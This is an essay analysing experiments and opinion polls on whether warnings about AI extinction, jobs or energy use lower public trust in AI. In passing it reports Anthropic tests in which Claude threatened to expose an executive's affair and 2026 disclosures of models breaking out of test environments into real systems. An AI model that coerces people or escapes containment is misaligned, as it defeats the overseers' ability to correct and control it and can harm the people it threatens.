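Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't reliably make people oppose it, even in warfare. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of military AI, contrary to the expectation it tested. One explanation it offers is that people who call AI high-risk may simply mean that it is an important technology. They might then want their own country's army to have it. The survey shows only a correlation, and the Observatory found no increase in support for military involvement in AI after its articles and videos. But if perceived risk and support can rise together, asking people how risky AI is isn't a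 good way to measure their support for it.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an experiment by Johanna, an Oxford master's student, comes closer to measuring opposition to development. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI. One article was frightening, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised the share of people who gave extinction risk the highest possible rating from 2% to 9%.

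All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences between the three weren't significant. The hopeful article also seems to have convinced more people that regulation would work. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in certain kinds of AI development. So a warning can make people want to pause some AI work, and a more frightening one may do so more effectively. But wanting a short pause on some systems falls short of distrusting AI in general. Johanna advises caution about the results, having tested many things without firm hypotheses.

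### Eight pages about catastrophe

The best recent evidence about views of AI as a whole comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* In this study, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little immediate difference. To check that a single reading session could change people's views at all, they gave one group a packet of frightening articles, called Doomsday. They had reason to expect an effect, because researchers at Georgia State University had already found that the way an article presents AI can change support for developing it.

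The packet contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from three real publications: an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and a report by Anthropic describing simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Four other groups read neutral material of similar length about language models or recommendation systems such as Netflix's.

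Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited Americans without a background in computing and randomly assigned them to the packets. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and had to pass a comprehension test to be included. The analysis covers 97 people who read the Doomsday packet and 718 who read one of the others.

| Question | Change after the Doomsday packet | Change after the neutral packets |
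|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society (five-point scale, higher is better) | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing (five-point scale) | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Worry about losing control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| Share who would prefer an AI doctor in 10–20 years | −6 percentage points | −2 to +2 percentage points |

The first row matters most. People who read the Doomsday packet came to see AI's effect on society as clearly worse, while the other groups came to see it as slightly better. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group, but the other groups are a good baseline, and compared with them the packet lowered ratings by about 0.5 points. The published statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.65. The drop is more than five times the 0.09 points in the 2020 survey. That comparison is crude because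 the two surveys asked different questions six years apart, but an eight-page packet could well have more effect than the single sentence used in 2020.

In the third row, the Doomsday packet probably made people more worried about losing control of AI, even though their measured worry fell after they read it. Measured worry fell much more in the neutral groups. Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading, and people evidently agreed less with the later ones, such as the claim that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Hou and colleagues called the result inconclusive, but they looked at the Doomsday group alone. The safety-testing questions changed too, but there the groups' answers moved in opposite directions, so a difference in the questions can't explain the gap.

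The question about doctors is a rare attempt to test whether frightening articles about AI change people's views of a use many of them value. After reading the Doomsday packet, fewer people said they would rather have an AI system than a human doctor manage their treatment in 10 to 20 years. The drop was 6 percentage points (P = 0.10). That implies a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 13 points to a rise of about 1, so the packet may have had no effect or a fairly large one.

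Even a clear drop would have been hard to interpret, because hardly anyone wanted an AI doctor to begin with. Most people who welcome medical AI want a human doctor who uses it to read scans or check for mistakes, but the question didn't offer that choice. It therefore couldn't show whether the warning made people who already preferred a human doctor much less willing to let that doctor use AI.

Hou and colleagues' results are good evidence that reading several pages about AI catastrophe can worsen people's opinion of AI as a whole, at least for a few minutes. They are weaker evidence about extinction warnings in particular, because the packet also covered offensive tweets from Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Hinton's fear that AI would flood the internet with false information. Either topic might have lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on society, and no group read about these lesser harms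 without also reading about catastrophe.

The report about Claude raises another problem for campaigners who want people to fear superintelligence but not ordinary AI. Warnings about future systems often use misbehavior by today's chatbots as evidence. Readers who then think less of chatbots are responding to that evidence, so their reaction isn't spillover in the strict sense. But it would still make it harder to confine the stigma to superintelligence. An experiment could test this by giving some people an argument based only on hypothetical future systems and others the same argument with examples from current products.

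### How long the effects last

A warning matters much more if it makes people hostile to AI for years rather than minutes. Bingaman and colleagues, the Observatory, Kestin and Soares, and Hou and colleagues all measured attitudes immediately after the message, and none of them questioned the same people again. The Observatory says earlier research found that about half of such an effect tends to last. If that were true of the Doomsday packet, the drop in ratings of AI's social impact would shrink from about 0.5 points to 0.25. But nobody has shown that it is true of extinction warnings, and the figure means little without the number of days or months it covers.

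Effects could fade because people forget the article or go back to using AI and nothing terrible happens. They could also grow if people see similar warnings every week. The 2020 result for people who read both sentences suggests that hearing the other side may quickly cancel the effect. If so, a survey taken immediately after a one-sided article would overestimate the effect outside the experiment, where companies spend a lot of money telling people how useful AI is.

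*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested repeated warnings, though about everyday chatbot risks, not extinction. Over two weeks, people used chatbots with and without a tool that warned them about risks as they arose. After using the tool, they thought chatbot answers were less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which was not significant. People can evidently learn to doubt particular answers without losing much trust in the system. However, the study was small, with follow-up accounts from just 45 people, so it could have missed a modest loss of trust.

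*Safety Nudges* also offers an explanation that could apply to extinction warnings. When some answers carry a warning, people may trust the answers without one more than they otherwise would. Similarly, if campaigners warned specifically about superintelligence and described medical AI as safe, people might become more comfortable with medical AI because nobody was warning them about it. This is speculation, since a label on a single chatbot answer is very different from a public campaign about a whole class of technology.

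At least one recent experiment measured trust in AI before and after a message about AI's risks. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes data collected from 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. The experiment varied whether the risks were visible or invisible and whether the information came from scientists, governments, AI companies or other sources. The description contains no results and doesn't mention extinction, so we can't yet tell from this experiment whether extinction warnings reduce trust. But it shows that researchers can easily ask about trust directly, and doing so would have made the Harvard and Observatory studies much more informative.

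To test whether extinction warnings cause lasting distrust, researchers would need to give one group a substantial article about extinction alone, another an equally gloomy article about a different AI danger, and a third something neutral. They would then ask about trust, support for development and specific uses, such as software that helps a doctor read a scan, and ask again a month or more later. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,600 people per group at the final survey, and more at the start to allow for dropouts. This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for Study 3 alone.

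## How do warnings about jobs, children and surveillance compare?

Critics blame extinction warnings for turning people against AI, but people also hear that AI will take their jobs, befriend their children and watch them at work. If those messages lower opinions of AI just as much, critics have no reason to single out extinction warnings. Hoes and Gilardi tested both kinds of message but didn't report how either affected general attitudes, so the comparison relies on separate experiments that used different messages and questions. None of these experiments tests a warning about children or surveillance alone.

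### A warning about electricity

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested a warning about a single harm, AI's energy use. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific into five groups. Two groups, about 860 people in total, read a paragraph of roughly 140 words about the energy used by AI such as ChatGPT, including an estimate that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. Two other groups read that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings, and the control group read nothing.

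The table shows the differences between people who read the warning and the control group, on scales from −100 to 100. The adjusted figures account for age, earlier use of AI, trust in scientists and the news, and other characteristics that people reported before reading.

| Question | Adjusted difference | Unadjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | −27.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 | −7.7 |
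| AI's effect on the respondent's own life | −5.7 | −2.7 |
| AI's effect on the respondent's own work | −5.7 | −3.7 |
| Planned change in chatbot use over six months | −9.3 | −6.8 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | +5.4 | +4.9 |

People who read the warning thought worse of AI's effect on the environment. They also thought worse of its effect on humanity, though that drop was about a third as large. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 61 points for the humanity question, so the drop was between 0.13 and 0.17 standard deviations. The warning had smaller effects on people's views of what AI would do to their own lives and work, and these were not significant without the adjustment.

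People who read the paragraph warning about electricity were somewhat less keen on AI, but their opinion remained favorable on the whole. They rated AI's effect on humanity in the low or mid 20s, compared with 33 in the control group. They also still planned to use chatbots more over the next six months, though their average was about 17 to 19 instead of 26.

Brodeur and colleagues also asked whether people would prefer ordinary or AI-enabled versions of four household products: a fridge, a thermostat, a security camera and a washing machine. These questions test spillover well because the warning was about chatbots and other energy-intensive systems, not smart fridges. The warning had no significant effect on preferences for any of the four. For fridges, the 95% confidence interval runs from a shift of 3 points toward the AI version to a shift of 11 points toward the ordinary version. The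 upper limit is about 0.18 standard deviations, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

However, people who read the optimistic paragraph, which was about AI in buildings, reported being 8 points more likely to buy a chatbot subscription (P = 0.02). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers may treat very different AI technologies as one category. If so, warnings about superintelligence could also affect opinions of hospital software. But with so many outcomes, one P value of 0.02 is weak support for that idea, and the fridge result counts against it.

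Brodeur and colleagues removed the fastest 5% of respondents from every group, so this should not have made the groups differ. They had also planned to exclude anyone who couldn't name the survey's two subjects, AI and the environment. They relaxed that rule after finding that it would have removed more people from the control group, who hadn't read about the environment. Following the original plan gives similar results for humanity and chatbot use.

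### Trust in AI after good and bad news

Brodeur and colleagues didn't report whether the warning changed people's trust in AI. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, asked about trust in AI in Germany in August 2025. In their first experiment, 862 adults read an article about research in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some versions emphasized benefits, and the others emphasized uncertainty, possible harm and accountability for mistakes. Some also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, some as precise and objective, and the rest as neither.

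When the article didn't describe the chatbot as empathetic or precise, trust was 0.43 points lower on a 7-point scale after the risk version than after the optimistic one. When it used either description, the gap almost disappeared. Averaged across all three conditions (empathetic, precise and neither), the gap was about 0.14 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. Among people who read the risk version, calling the chatbot precise raised trust by 0.48 points, enough to cancel the effect of emphasizing its dangers.

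There was no neutral article, so the risk version may have lowered trust, or the optimistic one may have raised it. In the survey by Bingaman and colleagues, the alarming message accounted for half of the gap between the two messages, and the optimistic message for the other half. If the same were true here, the warning's effect would be only half of an already small gap.

The second experiment, with 868 adults, was closer to a test of warnings about work. Participants read either an optimistic or a risk version of a text about a parliamentary report on AI and labor shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about brain-computer interfaces. Trust in the chatbot was only 0.11 points lower after the risk version, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 lower to 0.11 higher. People who read the risk version were more afraid of AI, but this fear accounted for only about a 0.05-point drop in trust.

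Using a chatbot may have mattered more to people than what they had just read about AI. But the two experiments also used different articles and subjects, so Silva Luna and colleagues can't attribute the weaker effect to the conversation alone. An article about layoffs might also have frightened people more than one about a labor shortage, which is almost the opposite of mass unemployment.

In both experiments, trust in AI was higher among people who knew more about it, used it more and liked it more. But getting the risk version instead of the optimistic one affected them about as much as everyone else, so familiarity with AI may not protect people from the effect of a warning.

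People can also trust AI less after reading news that contains no warning. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, surveyed 1,491 adults from a nationally representative US panel in March and April 2024. Half read about three advances in AI and half read about three advances in other science, with one each on language, medicine and dating. People trusted the AI advances less than the others in all three fields, by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

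These gaps don't measure the effect of AI alone, because the two groups read about different things. In dating, for example, one group read about chatbot companions and the other about the brain chemistry of love. People may find a chatbot companion less appealing than a fact about dopamine. The medical items, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer and an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, were more alike.

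Even so, the gap in dating was almost a full standard deviation larger than the gap in medicine, a much bigger difference than the electricity warning made to views of AI's effect on humanity. What AI is used for seems to matter more to people than whether they have just read something alarming about it.

Fear accounted for about 16% of the gap in trust in language AI but only 7% in medical AI, where lower excitement explained nearly half. If warnings reduce trust mainly by frightening people, they may reduce trust in medical AI less than trust in chatbots. But Nikolova and Angrisani didn't randomly vary how afraid people were, so fear may have been a result of distrust as well as a cause. Trust may also depend on what people think of AI researchers. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), people view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or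 scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is having unintended consequences.

### Which warnings people find most compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to see which would get people to act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They didn't test messages about surveillance.

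Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the person most likely to take action, such as signing a petition, and which least likely. To illustrate how these choices become scores, suppose 100 people see the same four messages, and each message's score is the number who pick it as most likely to make them act minus the number who pick it as least likely.

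| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will take your job | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| AI is harming children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| AI makes the rich richer | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| AI could end humanity | 10 | 45 | −35 |

The scores always add up to zero, because whenever people pick a best message they also pick a worst one. The scores show which messages people prefer, but they don't measure how strongly any message affects people. Extinction would score −35 whether all 100 people were willing to sign a petition after reading any of the four messages or none were.

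In the survey, messages about jobs scored highest and those about children came second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

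Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences between them. The choice of wording is a bigger concern, because three messages can't represent everything a campaigner might say about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist greatly lowered the mental health average, which was about zero without it. The three extinction messages may also have been weak examples, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

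Extinction came last, but many people still worry about such dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about humans losing control of AI. In their own five-country survey, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. So when people rate each danger separately, about as many are concerned about loss of control as about jobs. They seem to care about extinction but find other subjects a better reason to sign a petition.

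An average score can also hide a committed minority. A message that 45 people pick as most compelling and 45 pick as least compelling scores zero, the same as one that nobody picks as either. The first message would be much more useful to a campaign that needs a few thousand dedicated volunteers.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for extinction's poor result:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and may dismiss a message that contains one.
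- They underestimate exponential growth, so predictions of very rapid progress in AI seem unrealistic to them.
- They engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

They acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of these explains how people respond to warnings about AI. Their results count against the first explanation, since messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death but did better than messages about extinction. Google searches count against it too, since in August 2025 news about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots set off far more searches than "AI extinction" had ever attracted. The third explanation fits better, because parents can easily imagine a chatbot harming their child, and many people have seen photographs of Hiroshima.

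In their summary, Trippenbach and colleagues present their work as a guide to mobilizing the public. They want governments to reduce catastrophic risks, and they hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also protect against extinction. Their survey therefore asked what would make people act, not whether the messages would make them distrust AI.

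People can be moved to act without distrusting AI. Among the groups that Trippenbach and colleagues consider easiest to mobilize are keen AI users who worry a great deal about their jobs but are more willing than average to let AI manage their money. A message about layoffs could persuade them to sign a petition without making them give up AI. Many respondents may also never act on their survey answers. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

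Other evidence suggests that people respond to warnings about catastrophe when they read more about it. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, describes a pilot experiment in which people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned about such risks and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People are poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed. Still, these results can be consistent with the ranking test, because a message can rank last out of six and still persuade most of its readers.

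The ranking may also be out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their survey almost a year before the public warnings of September 2026, and those warnings may have made extinction seem less remote.

Campaigners with different aims also choose different messages. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories about inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. The institute based this advice on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people in the United States between December 2022 and August 2024. It wants people to understand AI better, while Trippenbach and colleagues want them to put pressure on politicians. Frightening stories about children might persuade people to sign a petition but still leave them feeling that nothing can be done.

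### Do everyday warnings do more damage?

The experiments used scales of different lengths, so the table below gives each drop as a percentage of the distance between the two ends of its scale. A one-point drop on a scale from 1 to 5 is 25%.

| Study | Message | Comparison | Attitude | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence on AI's dangers, including the end of humanity | No message | Support for AI | 2% |
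| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages, mostly on catastrophe | Neutral texts | AI's effect on society | 13% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 140 words on electricity use | No message | AI's effect on humanity | 4–5% |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | Article on the risks of a medical chatbot | Optimistic article | Trust in AI | 2% on average |

The largest drop followed a packet warning of catastrophe, but that was also by far the longest text. Among the shorter messages, a paragraph about electricity had roughly twice the effect of one sentence about the end of humanity. The figures therefore don't show that extinction warnings turn people against AI more than warnings about everyday concerns do.

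The table doesn't show that everyday warnings do more damage, either. The electricity paragraph was much longer than Bingaman and colleagues' sentence, and none of the everyday warnings was as long as Hou and colleagues' packet. People may also have firmer opinions about whether to develop AI than about its effect on humanity, and the same text would then change their answer about humanity more. Bingaman and colleagues' result dates from 2020, and the same sentence might have a different effect now.

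Both extinction messages also mentioned everyday harms. If mentioning those harms lowers opinions of AI especially strongly, it may account for part of the messages' effect.

Campaigners who switch from warning about extinction to warning about jobs and children therefore can't assume that they will do less harm to AI's reputation. They may do more, because these warnings concern products that people already use. Reading that chatbots are bad for children gives people a reason to keep children away from chatbots, but people can consistently fear superintelligence and still use today's AI.

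Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about their feelings toward AI but did not report the answers. Those answers could give a fairer comparison than any of these studies, because the headlines about extinction and those about immediate harms matched in number and style. If the people who read each kind answered alike, that would suggest extinction warnings affect feelings toward AI much as other bad news about it does.

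## Did views of AI worsen after the warnings of 2023 and 2026?

Experiments measure how one message affects a few hundred or a few thousand people, usually within minutes. Polls can track opinion more widely, and pollsters had already asked Americans about AI before extinction warnings reached much of the public in spring 2023 and again in September 2026. Americans were far more concerned about AI after the 2023 warnings than before them. After the 2026 warnings, answers to the most useful repeated question were nearly the same as in March. Other things happened in AI during both periods, so neither result settles what effect the warnings had.

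### The rise of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May. Pew asked people in December 2022, and again in summer 2023, whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the results from each time the question was asked, in percent.

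| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Sampling error cannot explain a 14-point rise in polls of this size. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5, so most of the rise came from people with mixed feelings. Pew used slightly different wording in 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples of what they do. The 2021 and 2022 answers are so similar that the wording change probably mattered little, and they show no sign that concern was already rising.

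OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks before the December interviews began. Most Americans hadn't tried it by then. By the following August, many had used it or read about students cheating with it, and OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4. Pew didn't ask its question between December and the end of July. A February poll, when ChatGPT was already famous and neither letter existed, would have shown how much of the rise came before the letters. Even monthly polls would have left some doubt about the letters' effect, because the letters were partly a reaction to the new chatbots.

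Concern then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. If a few weeks of alarming news had caused the rise, some of it might have faded as coverage declined. Chatbots kept spreading, so the plateau fits the chatbot explanation a little better. But this is weak evidence, because the warnings continued after 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, and Nobel laureates joined a call to prohibit superintelligence the following month.

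Answers to a different question suggest that any damage from the 2023 warnings partly faded. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The rise to 39% came before the warnings of September 2026. There is no earlier figure to show whether the 2023 letters had raised the share.

Gallup's figure rose by 8 points between 2025 and 2026. Pew's rose by 2, which could easily be chance. Pew's question may no longer detect much change, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 will give the same answer however much worse their opinion becomes. A flat Pew trend is therefore poor evidence that views of AI have held steady.

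### What AI researchers said in September 2026

The second burst of warnings began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

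Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time two senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon had said (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and said that companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

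Other AI news came out shortly before Coxon's resignation and on the same day, so a change in opinion around that date is hard to attribute to the resignation alone. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing journalists on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.

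The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, but people also heard President Trump oppose it because he feared that China would gain an advantage. A poll taken in late September therefore measures how the public reacted to all of these events, not just the resignations.

### Quinnipiac before and after

Quinnipiac University's polls offer the best comparison for September. For the first, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March. The second, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon's posts. In both, people said whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University (2026) also gives the answers from April 2025. The figures are percentages.

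| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44 | 55 | 53 |
| More good than harm | 38 | 34 | 34 |
| No opinion | 18 | 11 | 13 |

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points. Some of the rise came from people who previously had no opinion. Among those who picked a side, the share rose from 54% to 62%, and it was 61% after the September warnings.

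These polls could still have missed a small change. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, because weighting some respondents more than others made its 1,397 interviews about as informative as a simple random sample of 880. If the September poll was equally precise, the margin of error for the difference between the two is 3.3 times the square root of 2, or about 4.7 points. The observed fall was 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 2.7.

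The two Quinnipiac polls had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if opinion had truly shifted by at least about 6.7 points. The experiments suggest that the effect of a warning would be smaller. In the 2020 survey by Bingaman and colleagues, the one-sentence warning lowered support for AI by about 0.1 standard deviations, a difference that may have been due to chance. On a question that splits the public almost evenly, a shift of that size moves about 4 people in 100 from one side to the other. The two polls would detect such a shift only about 40% of the time.

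The effect on the whole public would be smaller still, because many people missed the warnings or ignored them. If half the country heard the warnings and 8% of those people came to distrust AI as a result, national distrust would rise by 4 percentage points.

The share of people expecting harm fell slightly between March and September. This is evidence against the warnings having raised it by 4 points or more, but only if nothing else had improved people's views since March. The share had been growing by about a point a month over the previous year, and would have reached around 61% in September if that had continued. It was 53%, so the warnings evidently didn't add a large increase in pessimism on top of a continuing trend.

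The September release also reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That total of 73% cannot be used to measure change, because the March release has no question about human survival. In March, 38% said they were very concerned "about AI", but this is not comparable with September's 38%, because people who are very concerned about AI may be thinking of their jobs or their electricity bills.

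The two September figures show that people can fear for humanity without expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Since 73% were concerned about human survival and 53% expected more harm than good, at least 20% of adults held the first view but not the second. The share could be considerably higher, because some people who expected more harm than good weren't worried about survival.

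Quinnipiac University's poll also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down. In the same poll, 81% thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). People who like AI can hold both views. Given four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A CBS News poll that month also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

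### Two polls without a baseline

Politico's poll came soonest after the resignations. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's posts. Of these, 17% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% called it "significant" and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) adds these three figures together for its headline, but people who see a moderate risk may not be afraid.

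The nearest earlier figure is in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is 10 points lower than the 37% who told Politico that the risk was significant or almost certain, but the different questions could explain the whole gap, since someone can consider a 10% chance of extinction significant without thinking extinction likely. Registered voters also differ from the adult population.

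When Politico also asked people to choose between two positions on AI development, 48% chose the position that AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% chose the position that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Someone who thinks AI is already good enough may be happy with the AI they have, so a preference for a pause is weak evidence of general distrust. There are also no results from before September to show whether that preference grew.

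About half of the people polled thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem powerful or important. Among people who see them as marketing, the warnings may do little to AI's reputation, but they may well hurt the reputation of the leaders who gave them.

The AP-NORC poll asked about speed. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and 64% said that AI technology in the US was developing too fast, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Other pollsters had asked similar questions earlier in the year:

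| Poll | Date (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | Not given | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the May figures from YouGov (2026). The polls show no sign that the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast rose after the warnings. In the Pew poll, 16% said they weren't sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave one of the three answers. Excluding people who were unsure, that share was 75% in February and 65% in September. Differences in wording or recruitment could easily explain the gap, so it isn't evidence that the public had become less concerned.

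The average could also have held steady because the two parties moved in opposite directions. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, the AP-NORC figures were 76% and 54%. Perhaps some Republicans followed Trump in rejecting a slowdown while some Democrats moved the other way. But Quinnipiac University had already found a large gap in March, when 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The wider gap in September may therefore reflect differences between the pollsters more than any reaction to the warnings.

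### Other reasons to distrust AI

Even if distrust had jumped in September, the break-outs would have been as plausible a cause as the resignations. People who learned that an AI model had entered another company's computers without permission had a reason to distrust current systems, whether or not they believed in a future catastrophe. The warnings and the incidents are also hard to separate because Marks cited the incidents in his warning. In September, after a summer of news about rogue agents, 52% of people polled by Quinnipiac University were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

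Fear for jobs has a stronger claim to have caused the decline that came before September. Three pollsters found that it had grown:

| Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |

Each figure is the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Among employed people in the Quinnipiac polls, the share concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete also rose, from 21% to 30%.

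Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to cut jobs rose from 62% to 75%. The share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, the largest increase in any age group. Both changes could reflect people at the start of their careers turning against AI because it threatened their prospects. But young adults may also have seen more extinction warnings online, and Gallup's figures can't rule that out.

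One person can have both fears. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which, he said, robots "came back and killed everybody". A poll that counted him as distrustful of AI would not show how much each fear contributed.

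Many Americans also distrust the people in charge of AI. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% said "not so much". Only 3% trusted them a lot. There is no identical question from before the warnings, but answers to a related one in Quinnipiac's earlier polls suggest that suspicion was already growing. The share who said that those leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026.

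It is hard to say how this distrust and the extinction warnings affect each other. Coxon accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, so readers who believed him would think less of the companies. People who already distrusted the companies may also have found him easier to believe. In either case, they would distrust the companies building AI but might not object to AI itself if someone else were in charge. They may not trust anyone else with it either, though. In February, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

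### The data-center votes

The clearest public action against the AI industry in 2026 came on 3 November, eight weeks after the September warnings, when US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

Opposition was already strong in March, when 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community and 24% supported one, so the dates alone do not show that fear of extinction affected the vote. Of those opposed, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. However, Quinnipiac University had read people a list of only these three reasons, so the poll did not measure how many opponents also disliked AI or feared where it was heading.

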